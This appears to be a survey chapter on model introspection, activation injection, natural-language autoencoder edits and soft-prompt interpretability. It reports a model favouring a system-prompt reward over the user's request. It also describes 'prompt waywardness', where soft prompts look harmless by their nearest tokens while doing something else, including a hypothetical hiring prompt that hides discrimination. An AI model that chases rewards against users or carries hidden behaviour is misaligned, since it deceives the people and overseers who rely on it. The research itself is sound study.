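Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the question about injected thoughts tests something a model can't read in its prompt. But they object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt steered the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models seem to be responding to something unusual in their state, whatever caused it.

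Passing this test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own states. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's ordinary processing.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspective access, provided the report depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through the model's own words and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. The experimental result matters in practice either way, because someone using such reports to detect tampering would get false alarms from unusual prompts.

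The models also often fail to name what has been injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses in Lederman and Mahowald's trials, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers had the model say the injected word before the question, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Correct naming dropped sharply if the injection stopped before the reply.

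They conclude that models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and name the concept only because the injection makes them likely to talk about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise finds that detection and naming depend on largely different layers. But the wrong guesses come only from trials where the model failed to name the concept, so those guesses don't rule out that the content helped in the other trials. Detection also depends on the concept, since Gemma reported some concepts far more often than others.

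### Moving one step of reasoning into a direct answer

A researcher can also write a saved activation into a model without first isolating what it encodes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave two models school-level arithmetic problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. They saved an activation from one token of the reasoning and used it to replace the activation at the same layer on the last token of the number-only prompt. The model then continued from there.

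| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one transfer gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average transfer at the best layer | 32.7% (layer 17) | 35.3% (layer 28) |
| Average transfer at the worst layer | 18.2% (layer 5) | 24.4% (layer 7) |

The third row includes problems that the models got wrong even with reasoning. In one, a 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings, and Llama's reasoning gave 240 grams for an amount that should have been 48. Inserting the layer 3 activation of the word "each" from that reasoning led to the right answer. But Llama's reasoning averages about 180 tokens, and the researchers tested half of its 32 layers, so a typical problem allowed nearly 3,000 attempts. The average success rate is therefore more informative than the best attempt, as it was in the search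 for layers that repair two-step questions.

As a noise control, the researchers took transfers that had worked on Llama and rotated the activation away from its original direction while keeping its length. 67.0% of these transfers still worked at a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original, and 20.7% worked with a completely random direction. So any disturbance of that size could account for about a fifth of the successes, perhaps by disrupting the model's preparation to answer immediately.

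The remaining successes may not transfer a solution. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best (33.6% on Llama, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter), although the reasoning has produced few results by that point. Activations from verbs worked better than those from numbers. The altered model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, hardly more than without a transfer. Many transfers may simply have made the model reason in writing again, with the problem still in its prompt.

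### A direction for each question

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and film recommendations. For each question, they tested the activations from the model's reasoning one at a time and averaged those that led to the right answer ($c^+$) and those that didn't ($c^-$). They then turned the last activation $h$ of the direct-answer prompt towards a combination of the two:

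$$h \leftarrow \|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}, \qquad d = c^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^-$$

This changes the direction of $h$ but not its length, so an unusual length can't explain the result. They made the change once, at layer 29 of Llama and layer 25 of Qwen, before the model generated anything. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
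| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Turned towards $c^+$ | 80% | 82% |
| Turned towards $c^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}c^-$ | 85% | 86% |
| Turned towards $c^-$ | 9% | 16% |
| Turned towards the average $d$ for the task | 46% | 50% |

The models generated an average of 19 tokens per question with the combined direction, compared with about 200 or more for step-by-step reasoning. However, finding the direction required the full reasoning, hundreds of test runs and the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge this. They also tried to predict the direction from the prompt alone, but this brought no improvement.

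Using the correct answer also makes the gain hard to interpret. Suppose the answer to a logic question is "True". Every activation that makes the model write "True" counts towards $c^+$, whatever the reason, and every activation that makes it write "False" counts towards $c^-$. The resulting direction could simply mean "True". Such directions would cancel out when averaged over a task, as the last row of the table suggests. The low accuracy with $c^-$ doesn't rule this out, because the researchers selected the activations for $c^-$ for leading to wrong answers.

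Arithmetic is better evidence, because a correct number is harder to get by selection. On arithmetic problems, the altered Llama wrote short calculations of 39 to 55 tokens, and on the school-level ones it was about as accurate as with full reasoning. The experiment shows that changing a single activation can start a short, correct calculation, but not that the model could have found that activation on its own.

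### Editing a description and writing it back

A natural language autoencoder offers a way to write a state without first collecting examples of it. Its reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so a researcher can edit a description in ordinary words and inject the consequences. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the planned rhyme of Claude Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse", they also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They added the rescaled difference between the two reconstructions at the line break, the only position they altered:

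$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common replacements. Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit failed about half the time. The researchers suggest this may be because the plan is spread over several tokens, because it matters more at another layer, or because the reconstruction is too imprecise.

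Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions probably works better because it leaves the original activation in place and cancels errors that both reconstructions share. On Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement did consistently produce "mouse", with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

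The successful edits are evidence that the description's mention of a rabbit corresponds to something that influences the rhyme. They don't support the rest of the description, such as the invented request to fix a poem, which appears in both versions and so largely cancels in $\Delta$. The edited text also contains the word "mouse" many times, so the vector might just make that word more likely, as any concept vector would.

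A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers took five descriptions of the token that ends the statement about the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and added the average resulting vector difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names an odd number, so the edit must have acted on something the model uses to choose its answer.

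Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. But a general shift from approval to disapproval might also make the model follow the user more closely, and injecting a random vector doesn't test for that. A better control would be to change "reward" to "penalty" in a description of an unrelated text and inject that difference at the same token. The behaviour also depends on the size of the stated reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

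## Learning a soft prompt and reading it back

Most of the vectors so far came from something a model had already computed. In prompt tuning, a researcher instead supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and gradient descent finds input vectors that produce it. Nobody chooses what these vectors mean, and their meaning is hard to recover afterwards.

### Training the input instead of the model

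Lester and colleagues developed prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models in which one half reads the input and the other half writes the answer. The procedure is the same for models that simply continue a text:

1. Freeze all the model's weights.
2. Create $k$ vectors, each as wide as a token embedding.
3. Place them in front of the token embeddings of a training input $x$.
4. Run the model and record the probability it gives to the correct answer $y$.
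5. Trace the error back through the frozen layers, adjust only the $k$ vectors, and repeat with more examples.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid P, x, y_{<j})$$

where $P$ stands for the $k$ vectors and $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the answer. With 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, there are $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ numbers to learn, about 0.001% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. One frozen model can therefore serve many tasks at once, with a different soft prompt in front of each input.

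Lester and colleagues tried initializing the vectors with random numbers, with the embeddings of common words, and with the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The answer embeddings worked best on smaller models, but the choice made no difference on the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights. That model also did well with a single vector, while most smaller ones needed about 20. Going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains.

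Soft prompts also caught up with fine-tuning as models grew. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, they matched it at 11 billion weights, with over 20,000 times fewer trained numbers per task. They sometimes generalised better to new datasets. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fine-tuned model. But on two of the six new datasets, fine-tuning scored one or two points higher.

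T5 was originally trained to fill gaps marked by special tokens, so it had never simply continued a text. Soft prompts often couldn't override this training, and on many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer. Lester and colleagues had to train T5 on ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps before soft prompts worked reliably at every size.

### Writing at every layer

Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) also learns vectors for a few positions in front of the input, but sets them at every layer:

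$$h_i^{\ell} = \begin{cases} P_i^{\ell} & \text{if position } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \text{the model's own result} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A soft prompt injects vectors at the input embeddings, and a prefix injects them at every layer. For 20 positions in a 32-layer model, a prefix would need about 2.6 million numbers, compared with 81,920 for a soft prompt.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi) ranks text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes from least to most expressive. Any text prompt is also a soft prompt, consisting of the text's token embeddings. Any soft prompt can become a prefix by copying the activations the model computes from it at each layer. Neither conversion works in reverse, because most vectors are not token embeddings and most prefixes can't be produced by any input.

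### What a prefix can and cannot change

Petrov and colleagues also show that prefixes have a limit that fine-tuning doesn't. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the text. If a one-vector prefix $s$ takes the share $a_i$, all the other shares shrink by the same factor, because attention always sums to one:

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "fresh" and 10% to "the". If a prefix takes half of the total, those three words get 30%, 15% and 5%. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "fresh", and no prefix at that layer can change that ratio.

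The output of attention changes in an equally simple way. If $t_i$ is the output without the prefix, the new output is

$$t'_i = a_i\,W_V s + (1 - a_i)\,t_i$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix in the model. The prefix adds the same direction, $W_V s$, at every position, and the text affects only how much of it each position receives. Within one layer, then, a learned prefix acts much like a concept vector. A longer prefix can add several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly use this freedom, since the model divides its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input.

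They tested the implications of this on small transformers that process lists of numbers. In the first row of the table, the model had learned only to sort in ascending order. In the other rows, it had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two to every number.

| New task | With a prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|
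| Sort in descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Do one chosen task out of the four | 90–98% | High |
| Sort in ascending order, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Replace each number with how often it occurs | 0–1% | 92% |

The 92% in the last row came from a low-rank update to the weights with exactly as many trained numbers as the prefix, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. It could select one of the model's existing skills or combine two, but it couldn't add a skill that required the model to attend to its input in a new way. T5's trouble with ordinary text may have a similar cause.

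The limit is strict only within a layer, because the added direction changes the next layer's input and therefore its attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can change attention patterns in language models considerably, more so when the prefix is long relative to the input, and concludes that this limit is not why prefix tuning performs poorly. The two findings are compatible, because taking attention away from the text changes the pattern even when the proportions within the text stay fixed, and in later layers those proportions can change too. But the disagreement about large models remains, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to them.

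Other theoretical results depend on whether one may choose the model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right prompt. It also constructs datasets that a given single layer can't memorise with a prompt of any length. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) studies the same problem for models that are already trained. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing. On this account, no prompt can make the model perform some tasks, and those tasks require changing the weights.

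### How much text fits into one vector

Despite the limit on new skills, a soft prompt can hold a lot of content. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make a frozen model recite one text. Each text needed its own vector and up to 5,000 training steps. The table gives the longest texts for which the model predicted over 99% of the tokens correctly.

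| Model | Book excerpts | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

The vector accounts for about 1,094 of the 1,568 tokens, measured against the same model without it. The model could guess many of the other tokens because it always had the correct preceding ones, and many words in a novel are predictable from context. Random words are much harder to guess this way, which is why the texts in the last column are shorter. The vector reduced the model's total uncertainty (its cross-entropy over the text) by similar amounts for both, about 4,870 for novels and 4,540 for random words. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that each model has a fixed capacity per vector, and that a text fits if its uncertainty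 is below that capacity.

There is also an upper bound from counting bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can distinguish at most $2^{65{,}536}$ cases, and a token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}860 \text{ tokens}$$

Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 1,094 tokens is 28% of this. The method saves input positions but not disk space, because the vector takes up slightly more storage than the text it replaces. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

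Reciting a text doesn't require the model to attend to an input in a new way, so this capacity doesn't contradict the failures at sorting. The task of an ordinary soft prompt is also harder than that of these vectors, because the prompt has to work on inputs that weren't in its training data.

### Why the nearest tokens mislead

Many unrelated vectors can have the same effect. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text from different random starting points, and these were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The straight line between any two of them also passed through vectors that caused the model to make mistakes.

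The loss doesn't reward a vector for being close to a real token, either. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. The soft prompt passes through every layer of the model, and these layers can amplify small differences between two vectors with the same nearest token.

Looking up the nearest tokens is still the obvious way to read a soft prompt, and it does give some information. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest neighbours of a learned vector often formed a tight group, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while those of random vectors did not. Prompts for a set of yes/no questions often had neighbours like "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of those questions were about nature or science. But the neighbours made little sense when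 read in sequence. They also included names of the possible answers, partly because some vectors had been initialized at the embeddings of those names.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, show how badly this kind of reading can fail. They chose an unrelated text and trained a soft prompt that had to solve a task while staying close to that text's token embeddings $e$:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - e\|^2}{k}$$

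With $\gamma = 0.01$, the pull towards the text made nearly all the nearest tokens match it while still allowing the vectors to be trained for the task. The researchers used GPT-2 Large and 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and half random sentences. The table compares the resulting prompts with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. The last column gives the word overlap between the nearest tokens and the unrelated text.

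| Task | Ordinary soft prompt | Tied to an unrelated text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On average, the relative loss in accuracy was under 2%. One prompt sorted news articles correctly 89.2% of the time, although its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated films, although its nearest tokens spelled out a line of computer code. Keeping the prompt close to a correct description of the task reduced accuracy about as much as keeping it close to an irrelevant one, so being near the right words did not help. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the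 largest.

The experiment shows that a soft prompt's nearest tokens can't be trusted, but not that they are always wrong for ordinary soft prompts, since these prompts were deliberately misleading. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The nearest tokens could describe a fair procedure while the prompt discriminates against a minority, and customers might not notice if their tests include few people from that group.

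### Asking the model what its soft prompt means

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) instead uses the model's own layers to read soft prompts. Its method, InSPEcT, is a version of Patchscopes that copies the activations at every soft prompt position into the same number of placeholders in a second prompt. That prompt lists a few other tasks with their possible answers, so the model should continue with a description of the task the vectors encode.

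The researchers tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on the tasks from the waywardness experiments, with soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. They left out the question-type task because neither accuracy nor readability was good on it. Many of the descriptions for the other tasks were clear, such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best ones named every possible answer and had a word overlap of 0.8–0.9 with a reference description. The researchers wrote one reference per task and had ChatGPT paraphrase it to produce the others.

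As training raised a soft prompt's accuracy on its task, the model's descriptions of the prompt also improved. Longer prompts were easier to read too, perhaps because each vector had to hold less information. Ramati and colleagues take the descriptions to be the model's interpretation of the prompt, which would make better prompts easier to describe. But part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. Training a soft prompt on film reviews makes the words "positive" and "negative" more probable, so they may appear in a description even if the model has not recognised the task. A good test would be to compare descriptions for two tasks that share the same answers but differ in what the model has to judge.

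InSPEcT also exposed unintended shortcuts that soft prompts had learned. The researchers trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words in SNLI predict the answer, so a model can score well without comparing the sentences. When prompted for the features the task used, the model began to output such words early in training, while other common words appeared slightly less often.

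The descriptions also corresponded to the model's behaviour. If one sentence follows from the other in 65% of the examples containing "outside", and the model says it does in 70% of them, its bias is five percentage points. This bias was usually positive when the description mentioned the word in question, and centred on zero when it didn't. The comparison uses many checkpoints from only ten prompts, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Ramati and colleagues also point out that they didn't edit a description, turn it back into vectors and check whether the bias changed.

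### Training a translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (May 2026) reported in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that InSPEcT depends heavily on the choice of source and target layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ layer pairs, most of which yield nonsense, and searching them takes about 25 minutes per task. The search also needs the correct description, which a researcher with an unknown soft prompt doesn't have.

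They instead trained a model to read soft prompts, as LatentQA and Activation Oracles do for activations. They generated 5,500 small classification tasks, trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each, and fine-tuned a copy of the model, the translator, to turn the vectors into the list of possible answers. On held-out tasks, the translator listed 80% of the answers. InSPEcT, using a single pair of layers that the researchers had chosen on other tasks, listed none. For a soft prompt about musical instruments, the translator listed all five correct answers but added harp, cello and banjo, while InSPEcT produced text about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe.

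The translator also did well on the datasets that Ramati and colleagues had used, where InSPEcT could again search for layers. On question types, the translator named 83% of the answers, while InSPEcT named 16%. Many other kinds of tasks, such as summarising and translating, were harder. A second translator was trained on 539 such tasks, but the word overlap between its descriptions and the original instructions was only 0.24, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. When Kongsomjit and colleagues used the descriptions as ordinary prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

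The weak point is the training labels, which describe the task each soft prompt was supposed to learn, not what it learned. A translator trained on them would probably describe an SNLI prompt as a comparison of two sentences and never mention that the prompt relies on words like "outside". Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximations, since nobody knows the true description of a soft prompt.

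A description may also be hard to obtain because a soft prompt has meaning only together with an input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) reported that ten trained vectors made a frozen Qwen model add or multiply a short list of numbers, without any instruction in words. When the researchers asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question kept the context in which the vectors had been trained, the model described the task, and the description was often exactly right. The context may have helped by putting the vectors back in the conditions they were trained for, but it also lets the model start solving the problem and describe what it is doing.

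### The price of a readable prompt

Researchers can also try to make a soft prompt readable from the start. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for this. The tokens nearest to the soft prompt must behave like it (faithfulness), and a person must be able to understand them (scrutability). The waywardness prompts are scrutable but not faithful.

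Restricting the prompt to real tokens guarantees faithfulness. One method, called PEZ, replaces each prompt vector with the nearest token embedding at every training step, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original vectors. On yes/no questions with a small T5, ordinary soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt.

For scrutability, Patel and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token $P_i$ of a prompt easy to predict from the ones before it:

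$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(P_i \mid P_{<i})\right)$$

They added a reward for low perplexity to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts made of real tokens. The table shows its five-token prompts for classifying film reviews with a small version of GPT-2.

| Reward | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
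| Accuracy and some fluency | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Fluency only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |

Giving up ten percentage points of accuracy did not make the prompt easier to understand. Perplexity is a poor measure of readability because repetition also lowers it. One of the longer prompts consisted only of the words "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. With a better measure, making prompts readable might reduce accuracy less. The models in these experiments were also small and poor at following instructions, so a clear sentence was unlikely to work well as a prompt.

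Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, avoid most of the loss in accuracy by keeping the prompt in vector form. They rebuild it as a weighted sum of concept vectors, each of which starts as the encoding of a sentence GPT-4o wrote about one of the classes. With the full training data and a one-vector prompt on BERT, an older language model, the rebuilt prompt reached 90.7% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 91.0% for the original. But training adjusts the concept vectors as well as the weights, so a vector may drift away from the sentence that labels it. The same problem makes nearest tokens unreliable. They did compare the concepts' weights with those of a simple classifier built on the same concepts, and found correlations of about 0.6 on film reviews.

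### Teaching a model a new word

A soft prompt comes before the input, whereas *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) puts the learned vector inside a sentence, as the embedding of a new word. The method adds the word to the model's vocabulary and starts its embedding as a copy of a neutral word's, such as that of "accurate". It then attaches a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the blank, and trains only that word's embedding. The training data pairs each question with an answer that has the desired trait and one that doesn't, and the loss favours the first.

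The researchers then ask the model what the word means. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had learned one word from deliberately wrong answers and had never seen a description of it. The model described the answers as "like a digital shrug", lacking complete or meaningful content.

A fluent definition could still be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues test it by replacing the new word in the prompt with the definition, which they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% means the model's usual behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples. The last column shows the best single word from the model's lists of synonyms.

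| Trait | New word | Model's definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the definitions achieved 83% and the new words themselves 92%. The exception is the word that made the model say "like" all the time, which the model used correctly but could not define well. A vector can therefore control behaviour that the model doesn't describe. The test measures only one trait, so a definition that makes answers wrong in a different way from the new word would still score well. The 127% shows that the two don't have identical effects.

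These definitions seem better than most descriptions of soft prompts, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. One likely reason is that the new word is used as an adjective, and the model's training included many definitions of adjectives. The wording of the questions also helps. In one version, the researchers repeated the training phrase "Give me a ___ answer" in the request for synonyms, to make sure the word had its trained effect. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, the description depended on keeping the original context.

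Learned embeddings can also develop unusually large norms. Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the norm close to one, which improved results somewhat when they trained with several phrasings. A vector that works only because of its extreme norm may be less useful in a new sentence, much as an activation injected at the wrong scale can produce a fluent but wrong description.

### Moving a soft prompt to another model

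A soft prompt can be reused for similar tasks on the model it was trained for. Lester and colleagues trained one to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora, then used it to detect paraphrases in another dataset. The prompt was 76.3% accurate, compared with 73.1% for a fine-tuned model. Petrov and colleagues cite several studies in which prefixes worked on similar tasks or provided a better starting point for training on a new one.

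Copying the vectors into an unrelated model is unlikely to work, for the same reason that activations need translating between models. A researcher could fit a map between the two embedding tables, using tokens that both vocabularies contain. But the map would be accurate mainly near the embeddings of real tokens, and soft prompts can lie elsewhere. Small errors might also matter, since a blend of two working vectors often failed to reproduce the text in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments. A prompt for a broad task may be less fragile than one for reciting a text word for word.

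Words can transfer between models more easily. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers, it included "lack" in its list. "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to a person, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google and may share training data, so "lack" might not work on models from other developers.

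One can therefore transfer a soft prompt by describing the vector in words and giving the description to the other model, but much can get lost. Even on the original model, the translator's descriptions kept only about a third of the soft prompt's performance. Someone who still has the training examples would do better to train a new soft prompt for the other model, since that means learning only about 80,000 numbers.
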